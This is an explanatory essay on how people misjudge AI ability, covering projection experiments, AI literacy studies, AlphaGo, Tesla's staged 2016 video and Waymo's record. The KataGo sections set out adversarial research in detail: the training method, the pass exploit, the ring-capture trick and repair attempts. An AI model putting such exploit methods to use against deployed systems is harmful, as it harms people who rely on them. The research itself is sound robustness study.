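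ChatGPT did equally well at every level of difficulty, so participants who knew this should have responded only to whether it had succeeded, not to how hard the problem was. The sizes of the two effects are less certain than their direction. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so they may have generalised from another hard problem partly because it was similar. Dreyfuss and Raux note that this would enlarge the effect for successes and shrink it for failures.

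### Why projection leads to all or nothing

A wrong first impression might not matter much if people corrected it as they used the system. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore analyzed what happens to a manager who sees plenty of results but keeps projecting fully. They used the Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which a person acts sensibly on a belief, and that belief fits the results of those actions as well as any belief the person's mistaken model of the world allows. The person then has no reason to change either the belief or the actions.

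Suppose people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while an AI system solves 66% of both. The best policy is to give the AI the hard problems and leave the easy ones to people. A manager may start with this policy, but she won't keep it. She sees the AI solve 66% of the hard problems, nearly three times the human rate, and infers that its ability is high. Under the Rasch model, one of the simplest formulas for scoring tests, a person that good would also solve about 96% of the easy problems, so she gives the AI those as well.

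The AI now fails a third of the easy problems. She assumes a single ability level explains all its results, so she looks for the level that best fits its results on the easy and hard problems together. Under the same formula, that level implies success rates of 90% on the easy problems and 42% on the hard ones. These figures are wrong, but both are above the human rates, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

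If the AI had done worse overall, the best-fitting ability would have fallen below the human level, and she would have stopped using it for both kinds of problem. She would then see no more results that could correct her pessimism. The model can therefore always settle on using no AI, but never on using it for only one kind of problem. In an extension where the technology keeps improving, managers who project are too late to adopt it and then use it for too much.

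The theory describes an extreme case, since a manager who counted successes on each kind of problem would notice the mistake. To see what people do in practice, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants the same choice with the same success rates. Each participant assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI. Thirty had a blue border (easy for people) and 30 had a green border (hard for people). For each problem, participants learned whether their pick had succeeded and received three cents if it had. At the end they chose who would handle ten more problems of each colour, for a larger reward.

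Half the participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo, answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and a description of what Morgan did. The other half used a "black box", described without reference to a person. Both versions had the same record. After 60 decisions, 34% of the participants with Morgan gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems, which 55% of participants did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box.

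These percentages come from the second round of the experiment, which had groups of only 59 and 58 people. In the first round, which had groups of 150 and 159, fewer people also gave everything to the black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice, so the drop in overuse is better supported than the rise in good decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many people in the first round had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so in the second they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

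Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants found the policy that, according to the theory, a full projector can never keep to. Those who missed it also gave up fairly few correct answers. On the 20 final problems, the best policy would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, giving every problem to the AI would yield 13.2, and using only people would yield 10.1. A participant who trusted Morgan too much still did better than one who refused to use it. That ranking could be different in work where errors on easy tasks do serious harm.

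### Errors that no person would make

Projection can also make people underrate a system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a parenting advice website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a user's question with a stock of questions whose answers people have already checked, and shows the answer to the closest match rather than composing its own. When it makes a mistake, it therefore usually gives a sound answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

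Some of these mistakes look more natural than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice about whether to put the seat in the front or the back of the car, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither helps, but a person who misunderstood the question could have given the first answer and would be unlikely to give the second.

The economists searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents rated how useful each answer was and estimated the chance that a reasonable human would have misunderstood the question in that way. Five pairs qualified because their two answers were equally useless but one was much stranger than the other.

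The experiment's 905 participants had young children, were expecting a child or hoped to have one. They read three good answers from Dewey and then two bad ones. One group saw the more natural mistakes and the other the stranger ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the strange mistakes, and the drop in Dewey's expected accuracy was 80% larger. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen natural mistakes and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, or about 15 and 6 people. The difference in choices is solid, but the difference in later use is based on very few people.

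Both the strange and the natural mistakes came from the same chatbot, Dewey, and users found most of its answers very useful. The strange mistakes were therefore not evidence that Dewey was worse than the natural ones suggested, but participants could not have known this. Across many chatbots, strange mistakes might well be a sign of poor quality, but the experiment did not test that. It does show that an audience can reject a mostly accurate system because of how its mistakes look.

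### How far people generalise

The mathematics problems all belonged to one subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people carry a conclusion from one subject to another. They took 16,347 questions from two standard AI benchmarks, covering 79 tasks in fields such as law, business, mathematics and literature. A participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate.

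For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how the AI answered one did not change people's judgements about the other. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would, and they used it to collect 18,972 judgements in the main part of the study. People evidently do not treat every success as a sign of general intelligence. They may think that a model that can do college physics can also do elementary arithmetic, but conclude nothing about its grasp of Japanese literature. Dreyfuss and Raux take this to mean that people see ability in mathematics and physics as closely related, and ability in mathematics and literature as less so. An inference within one field can still be wrong, because an AI system can fail even in the field where it is strongest, as Go programs have.

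Vafa and colleagues also show that a better model can give worse results once people decide what to use it for. They measure how often a model is right on the questions people choose to give it, rather than on a fixed list. In one example, a model can do only arithmetic. A user who works this out gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. A user who sees it handle the advanced material assumes it can do the rest. If that user gives it equal amounts of all three, it is right only two-thirds of the time, although it can answer every question the first model can and many more.

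When the researchers compared real models in this way, larger ones did better if mistakes did little harm. When mistakes were serious, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because brief contact with the largest models left people overconfident. The finding dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about which of today's models people misjudge most. But a gain in ability still helps users only if they can tell where it applies.

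### Awe and the appeal of AI

In the projection experiments, people formed wrong expectations because they did not know what AI finds difficult. Knowing little about AI may also affect how attractive it seems in the first place. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it.

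In four informal surveys, about two-thirds to three-quarters of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. When asked which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 senior executives surveyed at a European insurance company chose those who knew more about AI.

The first study compared 27 countries. People in countries with more AI specialists and more AI coursework were less enthusiastic about AI products in a 2021 poll. The pattern weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for income, education and life expectancy. But the amount of AI expertise and coursework in a country is a poor measure of what its ordinary citizens know, so the other studies tested individuals.

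In the second study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and related technology, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to handing in its text unread. Students with lower scores were more willing to use it. In the third study, 401 people recruited online took a different 17-question test, and those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Differences in general knowledge, desire for independence and openness to new technology did not account for the result.

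Careless answers might account for some of this result. Average reported use in the third study was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so someone who clicked at random would have looked like a heavy user with a poor test score. The survey began with an attention check, which removed four people. In the student study, the 42% who failed a similar check tended to score lower on the AI test, but the result held without them.

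The fourth study examined why people with low test scores were more inclined to prefer AI than others were. In it, 1,006 people, chosen to match the US population, said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. They also rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with low scores again leaned more toward AI, and they also found it more magical. How magical people found AI statistically explained part of the difference in preference. A ten-question difference in test scores was associated with a difference of about one point on the seven-point preference scale.

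The fifth study, with 1,000 people, added questions about awe, which is what people feel when something is too vast to fit their understanding of the world. Hobbes similarly thought that wonder depended on not seeing a natural cause. Participants who knew less found AI more magical and felt more awe at it, which again helped to explain their interest. They also rated AI as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. The overall link between knowledge and interest was much weaker here, at about 0.4 points for a ten-question gap.

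Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical when people watch it do something that seems to require a human quality, such as humour or emotion. If they are right, the link between knowing less about AI and being more willing to use it should weaken for tasks that seem to need no such quality. The sixth study tested this with 1,099 people and 26 tasks. The least informed were again more willing to let AI do the tasks, but the difference was smaller for tasks that seemed objective. In a separate test with 202 people, those who knew less considered it less ethical to give these tasks to AI. A similar test with 203 people found no difference between more and less informed people in how capable they thought AI was, so the lower capability ratings in the fifth study may depend on the tasks.

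The last study, with 1,006 people, gives the theory its best support. The researchers wrote ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same line of work. One task in each pair called for human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial or caring for the dying, and the other was a task like checking an article's facts or analysing medical test results, which did not. Each participant saw only one kind. People who knew less about AI were again more willing to use it for tasks that called for human qualities, but the link reversed for the other tasks. Random clicking could produce this reversal only if the average preference were above the middle of the scale for one kind of task and below it for the other.

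People can be willing to use AI without believing it is reliable. In the fifth study, the least informed people were the most interested in using AI but had the lowest opinion of what it could do. The student study came closest to measuring trust, because the top of its scale meant submitting the chatbot's essay as written and the next step down meant checking its facts first. But a student might also submit an unchecked essay because they don't care much about the grade.

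Some people who are enthusiastic about a product after an impressive demonstration may therefore be drawn to it by awe, without having concluded that it works well. Developers also have a commercial reason to preserve that awe. Tully and colleagues warn that explaining how AI works could make it less appealing, and they suggest that companies selling to less informed customers might promote an "aura of magic", though they add that nobody should exploit such customers.

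### Correcting misplaced trust

In all seven studies, the researchers measured what people already knew about AI and did not teach them about it, so the results cannot show whether a course on AI would make students less willing to use it. The researchers came closest to changing people's attitudes in an additional experiment, in which 1,032 people considered having AI write a song for a friend's birthday. Half read about the "enchanting and magical" side of AI music and half about its practical and efficient side. The wording had no detectable effect on how likely they were to use AI, and it did not significantly change the link between knowledge of AI and willingness to use it.

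The black-box experiment had more success. The results suggest that people's expectations improved because they learned the AI's success rate for each colour of problem separately. By the end, participants who had dealt with Morgan still tended to assume that if it was good at one colour it was good at the other, while among those with the black box, expectations for the two colours had become unrelated. The plainer presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but this did not explain most of the difference in overuse.

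However, the first round of that experiment showed that lower trust is not necessarily better trust. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that simple notices about where a system tends to fail could help, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A user who has only seen a system solve hard problems has no evidence about how it handles easy ones, and such a notice would supply that information.

### Old chatbots and inexperienced users

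The systems in these experiments are old. The mathematics results come from ChatGPT 3.5, Dewey's conversations date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the undergraduates judged a sample essay from an early version of ChatGPT. The 82% score and the even spread of errors behind it should not be taken as a description of current models.

The findings about people do not depend on those scores in the same way. Participants inferred more from success on hard tasks than from success on easy ones because of how they think about ability, and they would probably do the same with a stronger system. Whether this misleads them depends on how closely the tasks the new system fails match the tasks people find hard, which researchers must measure for each new system.

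People's habits may change too. In the group that updated its beliefs about ChatGPT in 2023, only 24% said they had ever interacted with AI. Someone who has since used a chatbot every day has seen many more of its odd failures and may have learned to expect them.

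## AlphaGo, and the superhuman Go programs an amateur could beat

ChatGPT 3.5 was only modestly better than the average adult at school mathematics, so its failures on easy problems may not seem very surprising. But the best programs for the board game Go play far better than any person, and researchers have found that they too can fail in ways a beginner would not.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones never move, but a player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world championships. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), records that AlphaGo won the first three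 games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

Viewers could tell who had won without understanding the play, and the result was very strong evidence of ability. A program that beat players of Lee's standard only one time in twenty would win four or more games in about three of every 100,000 five-game matches. But five games are too few to estimate AlphaGo's long-run win rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, four wins in five are consistent with any rate from about 28% to 99%.

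### Move 37

The most famous moment of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players normally do this to stones on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it to a stone on the fourth, which by conventional teaching gives the opponent too much territory along the side. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator double-checked his screens in case there had been a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move itself was an error.

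Someone who has never played Go sees move 37 as just another black stone on the board. To be surprised by it, a viewer had to know where a professional would have played. Most people who admire the move have therefore taken its quality on trust. In an online forum post titled *What was so great about Move 37?*, someone who had often cited the move as proof of AI's creativity admitted that they had never played Go and knew the move's worth only from experts' accounts.

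Experts could not judge the game much better at the time. The American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, although Hassabis said AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from about the midpoint. They also disagreed about what decided the game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls move 37 the apparent turning point, and Hassabis says the stone proved decisive about a hundred moves later. But Yoo Changhyuk, one of the professionals DeepMind quoted on the day, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time.

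Later evidence suggests that the move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a stronger program from another developer, would have made one other exchange of stones and then played the same move. This confirmation is useful but not fully independent, because KataGo learned by a similar method and could share AlphaGo's errors.

Once a program has a reputation for brilliant moves that look like mistakes, its real mistakes become harder to recognise. Early in game five AlphaGo made another odd move. According to DeepMind's match record, it looked like a mistake but could have been "a creative and effective new move". But Hassabis wrote that day of an "initial big mistake", in a message quoted in Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind Wins Final Go Match* (2016).

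### How AlphaGo chose its moves, and game four

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so no computer can check them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrows its search through possible moves and replies with two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests which moves are worth considering, so the program tries fewer at each step. A value network estimates each side's chance of winning from a position, so the program can judge the position without playing the game out to the end. AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible from games between human experts, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

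The search can correct small errors in the networks' estimates, but the method works badly if the policy network gives an important move a very low probability. This seems to have happened in game four with Lee's move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that the program had put the chance of that move at less than one in 10,000. If so, its search had hardly examined the move before Lee played it.

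AlphaGo responded with a mistake at move 79. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that the value network still gave the program about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and that the figure fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after move 180. In game two, the program's estimate of its chances had been a better guide than the professionals' doubts, but a viewer who learned from that to rely on the estimate would have been badly misled in game four.

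### Was the program beyond explanation?

Many people described AlphaGo's play as mysterious. A *Wired* reporter called move 37 beautiful and wrote that machines were now capable of "moments of genius". Hassabis later described the play of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as chess from another dimension. Campolo and Crawford (2020) object to this way of talking in *Enchanted Determinism*. They use the title phrase for presenting deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) as magical and beyond current scientific knowledge, yet extraordinarily accurate. They argue that such talk blinds people to risk and lets companies avoid responsibility, because people can't be blamed for what no one could have understood. They are most concerned about systems that classify people, such as those that predict whether a defendant on bail will commit a crime.

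Their account of the match has some errors. They say that AlphaGo analysed "every possible move", but its networks were designed to avoid that. They also present Lee's remark that he was speechless as a comment on move 37. According to the British Go Association, he was talking about the whole game, in which he had never felt he was ahead.

A player can also work out what a move accomplished on the board, even though nobody can read from a network's weights why it rated the move highly. On the day of the game, the programmer Anders Kierulf pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) that move 37 made sense of stones AlphaGo had played earlier and that the program ended up with ten points of territory there. Google DeepMind (2017) collected examples of players trying AlphaGo's ideas. The company chose the examples, but they include world champions who said AlphaGo had changed how they played.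 Minocher (2024) criticises Campolo and Crawford, among others, for leaving out how Go players engaged with the program.

Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, goes further and accuses critics such as Crawford of denying that these systems are intelligent at all. But Campolo and Crawford's warning about risk doesn't depend on whether AlphaGo was intelligent. They argue that enchanted talk is most influential when a system succeeds, because success discourages people from asking where it might fail. Two years after their paper, researchers looked for such failures in KataGo.

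### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo appeared in 2019 and became the strongest Go program available to the public. It learned by playing against itself, and it too combines a neural network with search. Its search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

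They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played a very large number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but gave the adversary no access to its weights. Since a beginner that always loses learns slowly, they started the adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

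The adversary's first successful strategy exploited the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a few enemy stones left inside a territory can stop it from counting. The adversary left such stones, KataGo passed as though it had already won, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

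The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo itself. The new adversary won by capturing stones, and it beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. Even at ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary. Its training rewarded only what worked against KataGo, so it never learned to play Go well, and people do not make KataGo's mistakes. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors: amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

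A person could also use the adversary's trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anybody. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

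### The ring of stones

The trick depends on how captures work. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group. An opponent who fills the last empty point beside the group removes all of its stones.

The attacker begins with a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, leaving fewer and fewer empty points beside it. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the stones inside or breaking through those outside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker fills the last empty point and captures the entire ring, which usually decides the game.

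For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. By contrast, a human who knows the pattern can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the fault might come from its type of network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local test that fails for large rings. Another possible cause is self-play. If both sides have the same blind spot, neither will exploit it, so the training games never reveal the mistake.

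### Attempts at repair

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first was already under way. In December 2022, Wu began having KataGo play a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was in progress. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but researchers could train it further against each repaired version until it won again.

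For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that does not work up from small neighbourhoods. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but could still be beaten with the ring, so Wu's explanation cannot fully explain the weakness.

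| Version attacked | Repair | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same, with newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
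| Vision transformer | Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The rates come from different attackers and amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. Attacks took more compute after the repairs. A new adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but they could not produce a program that withstood new variants of the attack, even though people found these no harder to answer than the original.

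The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they cannot show whether the 2025 and 2026 versions still have the weakness. Beating the old attacks would not prove that a later version is free of it, because the repaired versions had also beaten them. A proper test would require training a new adversary against the current network.

### When a rare failure matters

AlphaGo's victory over Lee showed real ability, but it gave almost no evidence about whether the program had a blind spot for rings. Lee was not building rings, so a program with that blind spot would have beaten him about as often as one without it, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. Many viewers would have assumed that a program this strong would never make a beginner's mistake, projecting onto it what is true of a human champion. Wang and colleagues did not test AlphaGo, which DeepMind never released,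 so whether it had this exact flaw is unknown. But they cite an attack by other researchers that won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits.

Go players call a program "superhuman" if it beats the best people in ordinary games. KataGo meets that standard, which measures average performance. Its worst-case performance, in the situations hardest for it, was worse than a novice's. If a fatal ring arises by chance in one ordinary game out of 100,000, removing the flaw would improve the program's results by a thousandth of a percentage point, which no match could detect. But an opponent who can build the ring on purpose can use the same flaw to win most games.

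For many uses, a position that almost never arises is not worth worrying about. People mostly use KataGo to review their games, study openings and practise, where nobody is trying to deceive it and a rare wrong evaluation means one bad lesson for a student. Enthusiasts and professionals used it this way for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited its weaknesses.

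The reply fails where somebody gains from the system's mistakes. In a tournament with prize money, opponents have good reason to learn the trick, and more of them will use it once a few people have published it. Wang and colleagues give the more serious example of automated financial trading, where other traders could profit from steering a program into its errors. In such settings, a long record of good results offers little protection if it dates from before anyone looked for a weakness.

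It is less certain how far the lesson extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their adversary could practice without limit against a copy of its target. But Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be one of the easier places to build a system without such flaws, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs have strength to spare.

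A rare failure can also matter when nobody is trying to cause it, if the harm is great enough. Most people who encounter a self-driving car are not trying to make it crash, so its failure rate in normal use is informative. But a rare mistake matters more in a car than in KataGo, because it could kill a passenger rather than lose a game.

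## Self-driving cars: Tesla's 2016 video and Waymo's driving record

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a single journey, in which one of its cars drove itself from a house to the company's offices. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a list of its crashes and the distance its cars have covered, which is hundreds of millions of miles. Passengers and other road users cannot inspect either company's software, so they have to judge it from evidence like this.

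### How Tesla made the video

Tesla's video opens with a caption telling viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", that he was doing nothing and that the car was driving itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Zeus News reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car drove with "no human input at all".

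Most of what the public knows about the filming comes from Ashok Elluswamy. In 2016 he was an engineer on the team for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and sat in the back seat during the filming. By 2022 he directed Autopilot software. He testified under oath on 30 June of that year in a lawsuit over a fatal crash (*Elluswamy deposition*, 2022), and Reuters reported on the testimony the following January.

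According to Electrek (2023), Elluswamy said the team made the video at Musk's request, to demonstrate what the system could do. The engineers chose the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, and prepared a 3D map of it. They drove the route several times, and the test drivers had to take over on several occasions. Zeus News adds that it took multiple takes to get a run without human intervention. The press reports don't give the exact number of takes, but Electrek notes that Tesla reported 550 miles of autonomous test driving to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, enough for many attempts at a short route.

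The engineers also wanted to show the car parking itself with nobody inside. Claims Journal (2023) reports that a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot during one attempt. This Is Tucson notes that in 2021 anonymous sources told the New York Times about a crash. The Florida court later listed the crash, along with the staging of parts of the video, among the facts that the parties did not materially dispute. Fortune (2023) says that neither Tesla nor Musk mentioned the failures, either in the video or in public comments.

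Elluswamy said the video's purpose "was to portray what was possible to build into the system," not what customers could buy in 2016. That would be a reasonable defence of a more modest claim, since one unaided journey is enough to show that a car can make it. But the caption was in the present tense, and viewers could not tell that Tesla was describing a future product. Unlike Clever Hans's owner, who misled people because he was mistaken himself, the engineers in the car knew about the failed runs.

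### Showing only the run that worked

Selection means showing the attempts that worked and leaving out those that did not. Its effect is easy to calculate if each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a car completes a route without help only 5% of the time. (This figure is invented, since Tesla has not published a success rate.) The chance that it fails 60 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a company that films 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of recording at least one run without help.

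A car that succeeds 99% of the time is about 20 times as likely as this one to produce a perfect run in a single attempt. A viewer who thought the two kinds of car equally likely would, after seeing such a run, become 95% sure of having seen the better one. If each company can make 60 attempts and show the best, both will almost certainly have a perfect run to show, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.05. The viewer should then be only 51% sure, even though the footage could be identical to that from a single attempt.

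Real attempts are not fully independent, because engineers fix things between runs. These fixes make an eventual success even more likely, but they may also tune the car to one particular road. The 3D map creates the same problem. Even if the car had driven the mapped route perfectly every time, viewers would have learned little about how it handled roads that engineers had not prepared it for.

If the company in the example published its 57 failures along with its three successes, anyone could correct for the selection and estimate the success rate at 5%. A live drive would also help, provided that someone outside the company chose the route that morning and the company could not cancel after a bad start.

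### Human help, editing and prototypes

Undisclosed human help differs from selecting which footage to show, because it adds a person's ability to the machine's. The reports about Tesla's video describe drivers taking over in test runs, but not a person secretly controlling the car in the published footage. Whether a person is secretly in control is a common question with robots, since an operator can move a robot's arms from another room.

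In October 2025 the robotics company 1X let Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal try Neo, a humanoid home robot. Neo did household chores in front of her while an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it, and 1X told her so. Her audience could reasonably conclude that the robot's body was good enough for the chores, but had no reason to think its software could do them alone. They might well have thought it could if 1X had not disclosed the operator.

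Editing can hide failures within a run as well as leave out failed runs. A film-maker can cut the moment when somebody rescues the machine, or speed up a slow movement. Such edits make a poor system more likely to look impressive, so they weaken the evidence even if every remaining frame is genuine.

A rough, heavily rehearsed prototype can still be shown honestly. Tesla could have published the same footage with a note that the car was experimental, that the team had mapped the route and that earlier runs had needed a driver. The video would then have supported the claim that Elluswamy later defended, but viewers could not have used it to decide whether to take their eyes off the road in a car they had bought.

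### What the courts have decided

The most important case so far began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Autopilot would have limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator, and the car reached 62. It ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. According to the Florida court's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes.

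McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for watching for stop signs, and that the car could not stop in all circumstances. But he thought that with Autopilot on, the car would stop for a parked car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. There was no evidence that he had seen the 2016 video, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase.

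His own experience might have made him more careful. In the three months he owned the car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switches off because the driver is not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury hear those of defective design and failure to warn. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the two alleged design faults were that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed, and that the system arguably did too little to keep them attentive. Bloom mentioned the 2016 video in her order among the facts about how Tesla promoted its cars.

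The video mattered more in a second order four days later, which addressed Tesla's request to keep it out of the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Tesla argued that the video showed "aspirational" future capabilities. Judge Bloom answered that Tesla had not shown this was apparent from the video. An accompanying blog post might have explained it, but people could watch the video without reading the post. She also held that the video was relevant whether or not McGee had seen it, because it could help a jury decide what an ordinary consumer would expect Autopilot to do.

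The jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. Electrek (2026) reports that the jury awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Tesla says that a pretrial agreement limits the total to $172 million, but IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million* notes that the plaintiffs read the agreement differently. We cannot tell from the verdict how much the video influenced the jurors, and the order admitting it as evidence does not prove that they watched it.

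Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Musk (Fortune, 2025). She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the plaintiffs argued in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). By 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

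InsideEVs reports that a Florida state judge also cited the video in 2023, when he allowed the widow of a driver named Banner to take her claims to trial. He reportedly remarked that nothing in the video indicated that it was aspirational. A state appeals court overturned his decision on punitive damages in 2025, so his remark has less weight than Judge Bloom's order.

Other decisions about Tesla's claims have depended less on the video. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a class action by buyers of Tesla's more expensive driving packages. In *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, Tushnet (2025) explains the judge's reasoning that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on a package would have read Tesla's web page about it. YouTube videos of self-driving merely reinforced that page. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted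 a finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading, in a case about product names and website text. Tesla's December 2023 recall concerned the cars rather than the advertising, and its software update made driver alerts more frequent.

### Waymo's crash record

Autopilot needs a driver who is ready to take over. Waymo's taxis do all the driving themselves within their service areas, so their record does not show what would happen if Tesla's customers stopped paying attention. Waymo's record is useful here as a different kind of evidence from Tesla's video.

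Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares these cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. It also weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others. Waymo's crashes are counted regardless of who was at fault.

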